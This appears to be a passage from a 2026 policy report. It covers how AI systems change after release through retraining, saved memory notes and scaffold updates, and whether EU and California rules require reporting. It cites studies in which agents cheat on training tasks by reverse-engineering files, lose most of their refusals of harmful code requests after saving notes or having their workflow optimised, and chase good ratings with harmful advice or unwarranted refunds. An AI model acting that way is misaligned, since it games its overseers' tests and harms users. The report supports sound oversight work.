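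OpenAI sometimes changes a model without changing its name. It released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and, four weeks later, a new version for ordinary chat under the same name. The version used in its Work and Codex products didn't change, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). If an incident report named only "GPT-5.6 Sol", an official wouldn't know which of at least two models had caused the harm.

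Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post, describes weekly capability upgrades to Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's AI company, based on real-world use. This is the strongest hint of more continuous training, but it is weak evidence that the weights changed every week, because new instructions or tools could also explain the improvements.

Data from live use helps train the leading models, but in large batches. Cursor reports that Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with Musk's SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of data that captured developers working with AI agents. It still reached the public as a named model, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered its launch in July. In a talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson explained that, in general, people use a release, their feedback improves the data and tests, and a bigger training run produces the next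 model.

As of late 2026, the leading general-purpose models most likely change in discrete releases, while continuous or near-continuous training of live models happens in narrower products. Anthropic and Google may work differently from OpenAI, and any developer could retrain a model without announcing it.

### A bad update and its rollback

Discrete releases can still go wrong quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually exact timeline:

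| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI recognises the problem and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 | A full rollback to the previous version begins, and takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the problem and about five to remove the update completely. It published its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on the 29th, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In a smaller case in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had found more flagged content.

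The rollback alone took almost five times as long as one of Cursor's training cycles. ChatGPT is a far bigger service, and OpenAI rolled back slowly partly to keep it stable. But a company that retrained a model of that size every few hours would have to stop training before rolling back, or it would keep releasing new versions during the repair.

### How much does each update change?

Large gains in capability seem to depend on the amount of training, not the number of releases. When Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, it credited its progress to computing power. Its Composer 1.5 model used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first Composer, and Composer 2 added further training of the underlying model. All three versions came out in less than six months. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model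 from Cognition that scored 11% higher than its predecessor on a test of software tasks. Both models were built on the same pretrained model, but Cognition had made a hundred times more computing power available for the later training.

Some of the abilities that come from these larger runs could matter for security. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a version trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one task, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature, and it reverse-engineered a leftover cache file to find the missing piece. In another, it decompiled a program to work out how a third party's software was organised. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring tools during training. The model used them to cheat on exercises, but reverse engineering is also useful to attackers.

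A developer could release an intermediate version of a model every few hours during one long training run. Each update would look small, but after a month users would have the same gain as from one big release, with no date on which the model had obviously changed.

Propensities can shift with much less training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that later training updates the same weights that store a model's safety training, so that training can be overwritten. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which as few as 10 malicious examples compromised a model's safety training, and ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened it.

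Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) provide the most direct measurements across successive updates in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained each of three small open models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each round used 5,000 examples, and they tried all six possible orders. After training, they gave the models 240 harmful requests, and another AI model judged how many answers were harmful. They repeated the experiment with "replay", which mixes 500 safety examples into every round.

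| Model | Harmful answers before training | After three rounds, average | Range across the six orders | After three rounds with replay, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% | 1.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% | 2.1% |

Without replay, every model became more compliant in every order. One round of training on code alone raised Llama's compliance rate from 5.8% to 30.4%. Three smaller rounds of code alone, the case most like a coding assistant, raised it by 22.9 percentage points.

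The effect of an update depended heavily on the training that came before it. Llama's rate was only 10.4% after an initial round of science questions, but it averaged 47.7% at the end of sequences that finished with them. A developer therefore can't learn what an update will do by testing it on a fresh copy of the original model. Rates didn't always rise, and in one sequence Mistral's fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the last round, though it stayed above where it had started.

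The usual measures of quality would not have shown any of this, or would even have shown it as progress. The models learned their tasks well. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound alarming also fell from 72.4% to 12.3%. Users would welcome that, and a company that tracked only messages from dissatisfied users would probably see an improvement.

Replay prevented the damage, but it also made Mistral refuse 61.5% of the harmless but alarming requests, up from 13.0%. That increase gives a commercial developer a strong reason to use less replay.

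The results don't show how fast any real product drifts per day. The models are small, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained them on prepared datasets instead of users' reactions. Unlike at Cursor, nobody tested each version and blocked the bad ones. A larger model with more thorough safety training may well drift less.

Testing before each release can miss a gradual decline if the developer compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose a company blocks any update that lowers its model's refusal rate on harmful requests by more than one percentage point from the previous version. Twenty updates in a row could each lose 0.9 points and pass, for a total loss of 18 points. At one update every five hours, that would take just over four days. Comparing each version with the one that evaluators originally approved would block the second update. Jackson and colleagues name only CursorBench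 among the tests that Composer must pass, and they don't mention a test of refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's main refusal test has 240 requests, few enough to run on every new version even at Cursor's pace.

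## How fast can memory, tools and software updates change a system whose model stays the same?

A system can change within hours while its model's weights stay the same. In benchmark tests, notes that an agent saved from its own work raised its success rate by 3 to 17 percentage points, in one case after less than three hours of practice. Saved notes also made a coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. A change to the scaffold, the software around the model, can be larger and more sudden, because one release can reach every user on the same day. Almost all of these measurements come from benchmarks, so they show how large such changes can be, but not how often they happen in deployed products.

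### How an agent learns from its own notes

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a memory store that works in a loop:

1. Before each task, the software searches the store for notes from similar tasks and adds the best matches to the model's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. An AI judge reads the record of the attempt and labels it a success or a failure.
4. A model turns the attempt into a few short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. Successes produce strategies, and failures produce warnings.
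5. The software adds the notes to the store, ready for the next task.

The model behaves differently next time because its input is different. For example, a coding assistant's note about a library that breaks a firm's billing code can reappear in its input whenever someone asks for an upgrade.

No human has to check the notes. The judge in ReasoningBank was right only 72.7% of the time on one group of tasks, but when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, the agent did about equally well with all of them.

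They started each agent with an empty store and gave it tasks one at a time. The table shows the share it completed.

| Test | Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, about 680 tasks on websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
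| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

These figures are averages over the whole sequence, including the first tasks, when the store held almost nothing, so the agents' gains by the end may have been larger than the averages in the table.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a bigger improvement with ACE, the method they describe in *Agentic Context Engineering*. ACE keeps a "playbook" of short entries and counts how often each one helped or did harm. The same model does the tasks, works out the lessons and writes the entries. On AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as email, practice raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The practice took 357 attempts and about 2 hours and 40 minutes (9,517 seconds). When the agent had no correct answers to learn from, only signs such as whether its code ran, it still reached 57.2%.

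Newer methods may be faster. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports training 13.6 times as fast as ACE. At that speed, the AppWorld practice would take about 12 minutes, although the speed-up may not carry over to that case.

Memory can also make an agent worse. In a test of labelling financial documents, ACE's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had to learn during the test without correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also describe a sudden drop in accuracy with an older method that lets a model rewrite all its notes after each task. At step 60, the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the model had condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

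### How much experience does it take?

An agent whose model stays the same can improve within a few dozen tasks, but on many kinds of work current agents hardly learn at all. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table and column names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it helps to remember what a column such as "vrf" means instead of looking it up again.

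Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. If $\bar{r}^{\,sf}$ is the average score with experience, $\bar{r}^{\,sl}$ the average score without it, and $r_{max}$ the highest possible score, the normalised gain is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,sf} - \bar{r}^{\,sl}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}^{\,sl}}.$$

For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%.

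The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest kind of memory, gained 25.4%. This memory keeps the whole history of earlier problems in the model's context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained 23.9% with the same model, and a version that kept its own notepad gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained only 8.6% with ACE, which had been so effective on AppWorld, but 20.1% with the plain history. A method's success on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how fast it would change a product.

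Results also varied widely between fields, which the averages don't show. In sales forecasting, the top system had improved by the third problem and stayed better. Claude Code gained 65.1% there and 43.6% in the database task. But the top system learned almost nothing in poker, in studies of disease or, most relevant to a coding assistant, in adapting to a codebase.

*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes a database task in which a migration renames tables and changes data formats halfway through, making some of what the agent has learned wrong. The agent must notice which of its beliefs are out of date and keep the rest. Deployed assistants face the same problem whenever a customer changes its own software. A note that prevented errors in March can cause them in April, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

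Asawa and colleagues' sequences contain only tens of problems, and the longest they describe has 90. A busy team could ask a database assistant 40 questions in a day, so the measured gains could plausibly appear within a day or a week of real use. None of these studies tracked a deployed product over months, when a memory store might keep improving, level off or fill with outdated advice.

### When saved notes weaken refusals

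Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that the notes an agent takes during ordinary work can make it less safe. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful software, with and without those strategies in view.

The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent or shown it harmful examples, and its weights hadn't changed. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely uncritically on past experience.

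A second experiment tested whether agents would copy behaviour that had earned good feedback. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and their ratings. In one, a medical agent had earned good ratings by reassuring people and suggesting deep breaths, and it gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the kind of action that had been rated well over one that served the interests of users or the business. Without the histories, none of the models did so. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the result shows how easily such a history can mislead a model, but not how often real use would create one.

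The change can be abrupt. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, Shao and colleagues tested an agent with the same 10 requests after every 10 conversations. Its behaviour was stable until the test after conversation 60, when it became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had given a customer an unreasonable refund between conversations 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Ten test requests are too few to measure the drop precisely, but the logs are convincing evidence of its cause.

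A developer that tested this agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Retraining can weaken refusals slightly with every update, which gives a developer a trend to watch, but one bad note can cause harm in a single step.

Some agents write small programs while they work and save them for later, which carries risks too. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. Across 25 test cases designed around known security weaknesses, eight models created or reused tools unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

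Simple fixes help only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Deleting the harmful notes should work better, but someone has to identify them first.

### One release for every user

Memory usually changes a system gradually, and one firm at a time unless firms share a memory store. A scaffold release can change every customer's system at once. In many products, the scaffold runs on the developer's servers and assembles the model's instructions afresh for each request. If the developer changes a sentence in those instructions or adds a tool, the next request from any customer can use the new version. Developers can limit the risk by releasing a change to a small share of users first. Software installed on customers' own computers may also update later.

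Standing instructions are perhaps the fastest part of a system to change, since replacing them means editing text. In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), published on 14 July, reported that Grok had begun producing extreme antisemitism the week before and had called itself "MechaHitler". This dates the episode to within about a week, which is not precise enough to tell how many hours passed between the new instructions and the first offensive posts.

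When OpenAI recognised that a GPT-4o update had made the model flatter users, it changed the model's instructions that same night, before it began rolling back the update. Changing the instructions can reduce a fault within hours, and it can introduce one just as fast.

### How much difference does a scaffold make?

A model's scores under two scaffolds can be almost the same or differ by more than 20 percentage points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), one of the more careful comparisons, tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require general assistants to search the web, read files and combine what they find. The first scaffold was a plain loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third made the model write a complete plan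 before it started.

Counting every run, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the 86 harder questions ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 excluding runs affected by a software defect. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

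The plain loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so it is harder to tell how much of the gap came from how the scaffolds organised the work. This uncertainty matters less for incident reporting, because a real release can change the tools and the workflow together.

Results from coding tests vary even more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives scores for one model on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used an automatic search to find a better scaffold for 89 command-line tasks. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested two newer models on 53 engineering tasks. The table compares each model developer's own scaffold (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex) with an alternative.

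| Model | Test | Developer's scaffold | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 55.4% | 45.9%, standard scaffold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TerminalBench-2 | 58.0% | 76.4%, found by automatic search |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 69.8% | 75.5%, minimal scaffold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 73.6% | 75.5%, minimal scaffold |

The 18-point difference for Opus 4.6 calls for some caution because *Meta-Harness* searched for the scaffold and scored it on the same 89 tasks. The search also began from several scaffolds, including a hand-built one that already scored 74.7%, so the automatic search added less than two points.

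*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) provides the best evidence for small effects. It ran three open models under three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, which is equivalent to a gap of at most about seven percentage points between the best and worst scaffold, averaged over the models. The scaffold had a much bigger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another.

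These results are easier to reconcile if most of a scaffold's benefit comes from a few basic features. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) concludes that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can do nearly as well as an elaborate one. Replacing one good scaffold with another might then change little, while fixing a bad one or adding a tool the tasks require could change a lot. Most updates to a mature product probably replace one good scaffold with another.

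A system's score can change substantially while its model stays the same. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public SWE-bench leaderboard, where teams submit their own results, and found five cases in which a team had submitted entries naming the same scaffold and model on different dates. Scores typically differed by 5.4 percentage points between submissions, but in one case they ranged from 198 to 314 of the 500 tasks, a difference of 23 points. Because these are observations from a leaderboard, other changes between the submissions may explain part of the difference.

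A system can also change in ways that matter to a particular customer while its average score stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without making it better overall. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which tested agents on reproducing results from scientific papers, gives an example of how this can happen. Under Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from text printed by the papers' unmodified code and 3% from charts. Under another scaffold, it took 21% from that text and 31% from charts. A firm that depends on one kind of task could therefore have a serious failure after an update that looked neutral in the developer's tests.

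### More computation for each task

A developer can also give the same model more computation per task. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena's shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues had the agent make five attempts at each task and kept the best. Without memory, this raised the success rate from 39.0% to 42.2%. With the ReasoningBank memory system, it raised the rate from 49.7% to 55.1%, partly because the agent compared its attempts and wrote better notes. Together, memory and extra computation raised the unchanged model's success rate by 16 percentage points.

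The number of attempts is a setting, so a developer could raise it for every customer in one release, or sell extra attempts to some customers. The main limit is cost, since five attempts take roughly five times as much computation as one.

### Scaffolds that improve themselves

Software can design some improvements itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind ACE) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The software then tests the new version on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. It keeps any version that still works and can edit code, even if its score has fallen, because a weaker version sometimes leads to a better one later.

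The first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used for testing. After 80 rounds, the best one solved 50.0%, with the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model throughout. Its new abilities included viewing and editing parts of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and choosing among them.

The run took about two weeks and produced a new version roughly every four hours on average, close to the five hours in which Cursor can retrain its model. But the search has to happen only once, and installing the result takes no longer than any other software update. The best scaffold also worked with a model the search had never used, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. A developer could therefore spend two weeks improving a scaffold in private, then give every user a much more capable system in one afternoon.

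A mature product would probably gain much less, because Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately basic agent that had only two tools. They ran everything in isolated test environments and didn't deploy the agents. Automatic improvement also depends on good feedback. *BOXBOX* (2026) cites an evaluation in which gains were unreliable when agents had no unit tests, the short programs that check whether code works.

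Some agents also change their scaffolds during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its scaffold while it fixes software, mainly by creating and modifying its own tools. If a product kept such changes for later tasks, each customer's scaffold could develop separately, as memory stores do, without a release from the developer.

### Can a new scaffold make a model less safe?

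Changing a model's scaffold can change how the system behaves, though swapping one ready-made scaffold for another often seems to make little difference. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested how often agents take shortcuts that cheat on machine-learning tasks. When GPT-5.4 was moved from its developer's scaffold to a shared one, its cheating rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant. Starace cites a much larger study by Gringras, with 62,808 tests of six models, which found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety scores when the question format stayed the same.

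Optimising a scaffold for performance can make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, without changing the model's weights. The agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The final workflow asked the model for three independent answers and then had it choose one, which is a sensible way to catch mistakes in ordinary programming. When the request was harmful, however, the model tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous. Adding a safety instruction to the final step brought the refusal rate back up to only 13.1%. A developer that tested the workflow only on programming tasks would have seen a better product and released it to everyone.

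## Must anyone be told of a capability change that has harmed nobody?

Some capability changes must be reported before they harm anyone, mainly in the EU and mainly when a developer changes a model on purpose. The deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days start from an incident, and nearly every reportable incident involves harm. If a coding assistant becomes much better at breaking into servers but nobody has used it to do so, those deadlines don't start.

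Under other rules, the change itself triggers a duty. Signatories of the Code of Practice must update a risk document that they give to the AI Office, and developers covered by SB 53 must publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" model. The AI Act will require a new assessment of some modified high-risk systems. An assistant that changes only by saving notes can fall outside all of these rules.

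### The Code of Practice: updating the Model Report

When a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the market, it gives the AI Office a Model Report. The report describes what the model can do, how the company tested it, and why the company considers the risks acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, so the company defines some of the warning signs itself.

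Measure 7.6, in Zacherl's copy of the Code, requires a signatory that has reasonable grounds to believe something has "materially undermined" the justification to update the report, even if nobody has been harmed. One listed example is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances through further training, additional tools or more computation per task. Another is a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't.

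The deadline depends on how the need for an update arises.

| Situation | When the signatory must update its Model Report |
|---|---|
| The company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, and releases the change | Before release, after a full risk assessment |
| The company discovers later that something has undermined the justification | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware |
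| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | At least every six months |

A company can skip the required six-month update if the model hasn't changed since the last one, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment.

Even if a company finishes an update before release, the AI Office may not see it until afterwards. Measure 7.7 gives the company five business days to share an update after it is "confirmed", meaning approved internally by the company. A company could approve an update on Monday morning, release the new model that afternoon and send the document the following Monday. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately supplies an interim report with the justification.

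Changes discovered later can take much longer to reach the AI Office. Suppose a developer finds on Monday 7 December 2026 that its model has become far more willing to write attack code. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, although the developer can reuse earlier work that is still valid. If it needs all 20 days and approves the update on the last one, 4 January, the AI Office receives it by 11 January, five weeks after the discovery (ignoring public holidays). If the model had been involved in a serious cyberattack, the first report would have been due within five days. A risk assessment takes longer than an incident notice, but the Code has no routine, short first notice to tell the AI Office that a model has changed and tests are under way.

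The word "materially" also gives the company a lot of discretion. Its original assessment must include a safety margin for later improvements in capability, so a change within that margin may not require an update. But the test compares the model with the justification in the Model Report, not with the previous version, so the total decline counts when refusals fall gradually.

Somebody has to measure that decline, though. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release and to running quick, often automated tests at "trigger points" that they define themselves, such as by time or amount of training. A company that tests only at major stages of development could go months without noticing a slow drift that weekly tests should reveal.

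A separate part of the Code covers all general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk. Signatories must revise their technical documentation when they update a model and keep the old versions for 10 years. But the AI Office receives this documentation only if it asks, and companies that build products on the model may also have to ask for some of it. An investigator could use these records later, but signatories don't have to notify anyone when the change happens.

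### The AI Act: when a modified system counts as new

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout the systems' lifetime, and to check that the systems still comply with the Act. It doesn't by itself require providers to report each change they find. Article 20 requires a provider to inform the authorities immediately if it learns that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That can apply before anyone is hurt, but a gain in capability isn't necessarily such a risk.

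A change can also make a system legally new. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets those requirements, and a substantially modified system needs a new one.

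Assessing a system is different from notifying someone that it has changed. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and the only visible result may be new paperwork and an entry in the EU's database of high-risk systems.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. As quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, it says a change is not a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the system must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. For example, the provider of a recruitment system might document that it learns from recruiters' decisions every week, and set a maximum difference in error rates between men and women. The system could then change every week for years without a new assessment,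 as long as the difference stayed below that maximum.

The exception is sensible, because a full assessment every week would make such a product impossible. But it depends on the provider predicting how the system will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest exploring these changes in a simulated environment before release, and warn that the results could mislead in two ways. Small differences in what a system experiences might grow into large differences in behaviour, as small errors do in weather forecasts. A system might also settle into a stable pattern of behaviour that none of the simulations reached. Both concerns are theoretical so far, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave open how often either would occur.

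The provider also decides how much change to plan for. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment can cover many later changes that a narrow one would not.

Even planned changes can cause problems in other companies' products. In one of Schnurr's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses an AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the estimates now mean something slightly different from what they meant when the second vendor tested its alarm system, so that system may miss patients who are getting worse. The risk to patients has changed even though neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification.

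The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. The test for such modification has no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

It also works poorly for general-purpose systems. They usually have no conformity assessment, as Schnurr points out, so there is no approved baseline for comparing later versions. The Code's Model Report partly fills that gap for the most advanced models.

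### California: a report for each substantial modification

The main rule on changes in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies at deployment. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require them to send this report to the state.

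SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a report. A company could set that threshold high. It would have to follow its framework, because California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But the company can revise the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

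The law does add up small updates when counting the computation used to train a model. A model becomes a frontier model above 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a model were released at 95% of that threshold and each update added 0.01% of the threshold, it would reach the threshold after 500 updates, or about 104 days at one update every five hours. Any further training would bring it under the law. But the total doesn't measure what the model has learned to do, and new notes in a memory store add nothing to it.

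Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The office could learn of a dangerous capability before the public has access to the model. These summaries don't cover what customers do with a model after its release.

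A model's deception of its own developer is the only critical safety incident that can be reportable without injury or damage. Finding that a model is capable of such deception isn't enough. An assistant that became an expert hacker but stayed honest with its developer wouldn't meet the definition either.

California's legislators chose this narrow scope deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they amended the bill to limit certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". However, the law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such an employee could report an alarming new capability even where the company has no duty to.

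### Three changes that hurt nobody

A coding assistant can change in several ways after release. Its developer may release new weights every five hours, its memory store may grow as customers use it, or the developer may release a scaffold with new tools and more attempts at each task.

The comparison is for a hypothetical developer that has signed the Code, is subject to SB 53 and has a model with systemic risk. In the AI Act column, the assistant is also assumed to be part of a high-risk system after 2027.

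| Change | Code of Practice | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights every five hours | Covered if material, but each update may look too small | No new assessment if planned and within limits | Depends on the developer's own threshold |
| Growing memory store | Covered once the developer notices a material change | No new assessment if planned and within limits | Almost certainly not covered |
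| New scaffold | Covered before release if material | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance | Probably not covered |

The weight updates are too frequent for the Code's strictest rule. A full risk assessment with 20 business days of evaluations takes four weeks, and the developer could release another 134 versions in that time. To assess every update in full, the developer would have to abandon its five-hour release cycle. It is more likely to judge each update immaterial, usually correctly.

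The danger comes from the combined effect of the updates. The six-monthly report offers some protection, although a developer could release nearly 900 versions between reports. The AI Office should at least know that the release cycle exists, because a Model Report must describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

If the company relies on the Code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, it must compare each version with a reference model that either passed the full assessment or was on the market before the Code's publication. SB 53 has no such reference point, so a developer could compare each version only with the one before and never find a substantial modification. Outsiders would struggle to challenge that judgement because developers disclose little about how often they update their models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

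It may even become harder to tell that the weights have changed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes how a model could keep learning without changing the file its developer released. The paper identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of continual learning, because safety reviews and outside approvals apply to one exact set of stored numbers. If the method works in products, a system could behave differently from the approved version even if an inspector confirmed that the two files were identical.

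Reporting rules cover the memory store least well. The developer can assess the memory feature before releasing it, but the store then grows without any further release decision. If saved notes weakened refusals across a product as much as they did in Shao and colleagues' experiment, a signatory that noticed would almost certainly have to update its Model Report. Measure 7.6 doesn't mention memory, but the causes it lists are only examples.

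Capability changes can be hard to detect because hundreds of customers may each have a separate store of notes, and the standard version the developer tests may have an empty one. Signatories commit to monitoring their models within any systems they provide themselves. But if another company builds the assistant, the model's provider may have little idea how the notes are changing it.

Saved notes don't require a transparency report under SB 53, because the developer has neither modified the model nor deployed a new version. This gives companies a reason to prefer memory to training. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which presents memory as an alternative to updating weights, lists "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the drawbacks of retraining. With memory, nobody repeats the safety tests, even though the system's behaviour may have changed just as much.

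**The scaffold release** fits the Code best. New tools and extra computation are both on Measure 7.6's list, and the developer knows exactly when it will release them. If they materially undermine the justification, the developer must finish a new risk assessment before the release. The AI Act also covers this case reasonably well. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a change of "software architecture" as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and Schnurr suggests that official guidance should cover new tools and revised standing instructions.

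Under California's SB 53, a new scaffold around the same model is probably not a "substantially modified version" of that model. A developer could choose to count it as one in its own framework, but the law doesn't explicitly require this.

The Code is much weaker when someone other than the model's provider writes the scaffold. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Google DeepMind, which also makes models, helped build Big Sleep, but the paper also cites several outside teams that have built systems for finding such flaws. A company that only writes scaffolds has no Model Report to update. The model's provider must update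 its report if it learns that people are using the model in materially different ways, but by then the new system may already be in wide use.

### Do the rules assume a fixed product?

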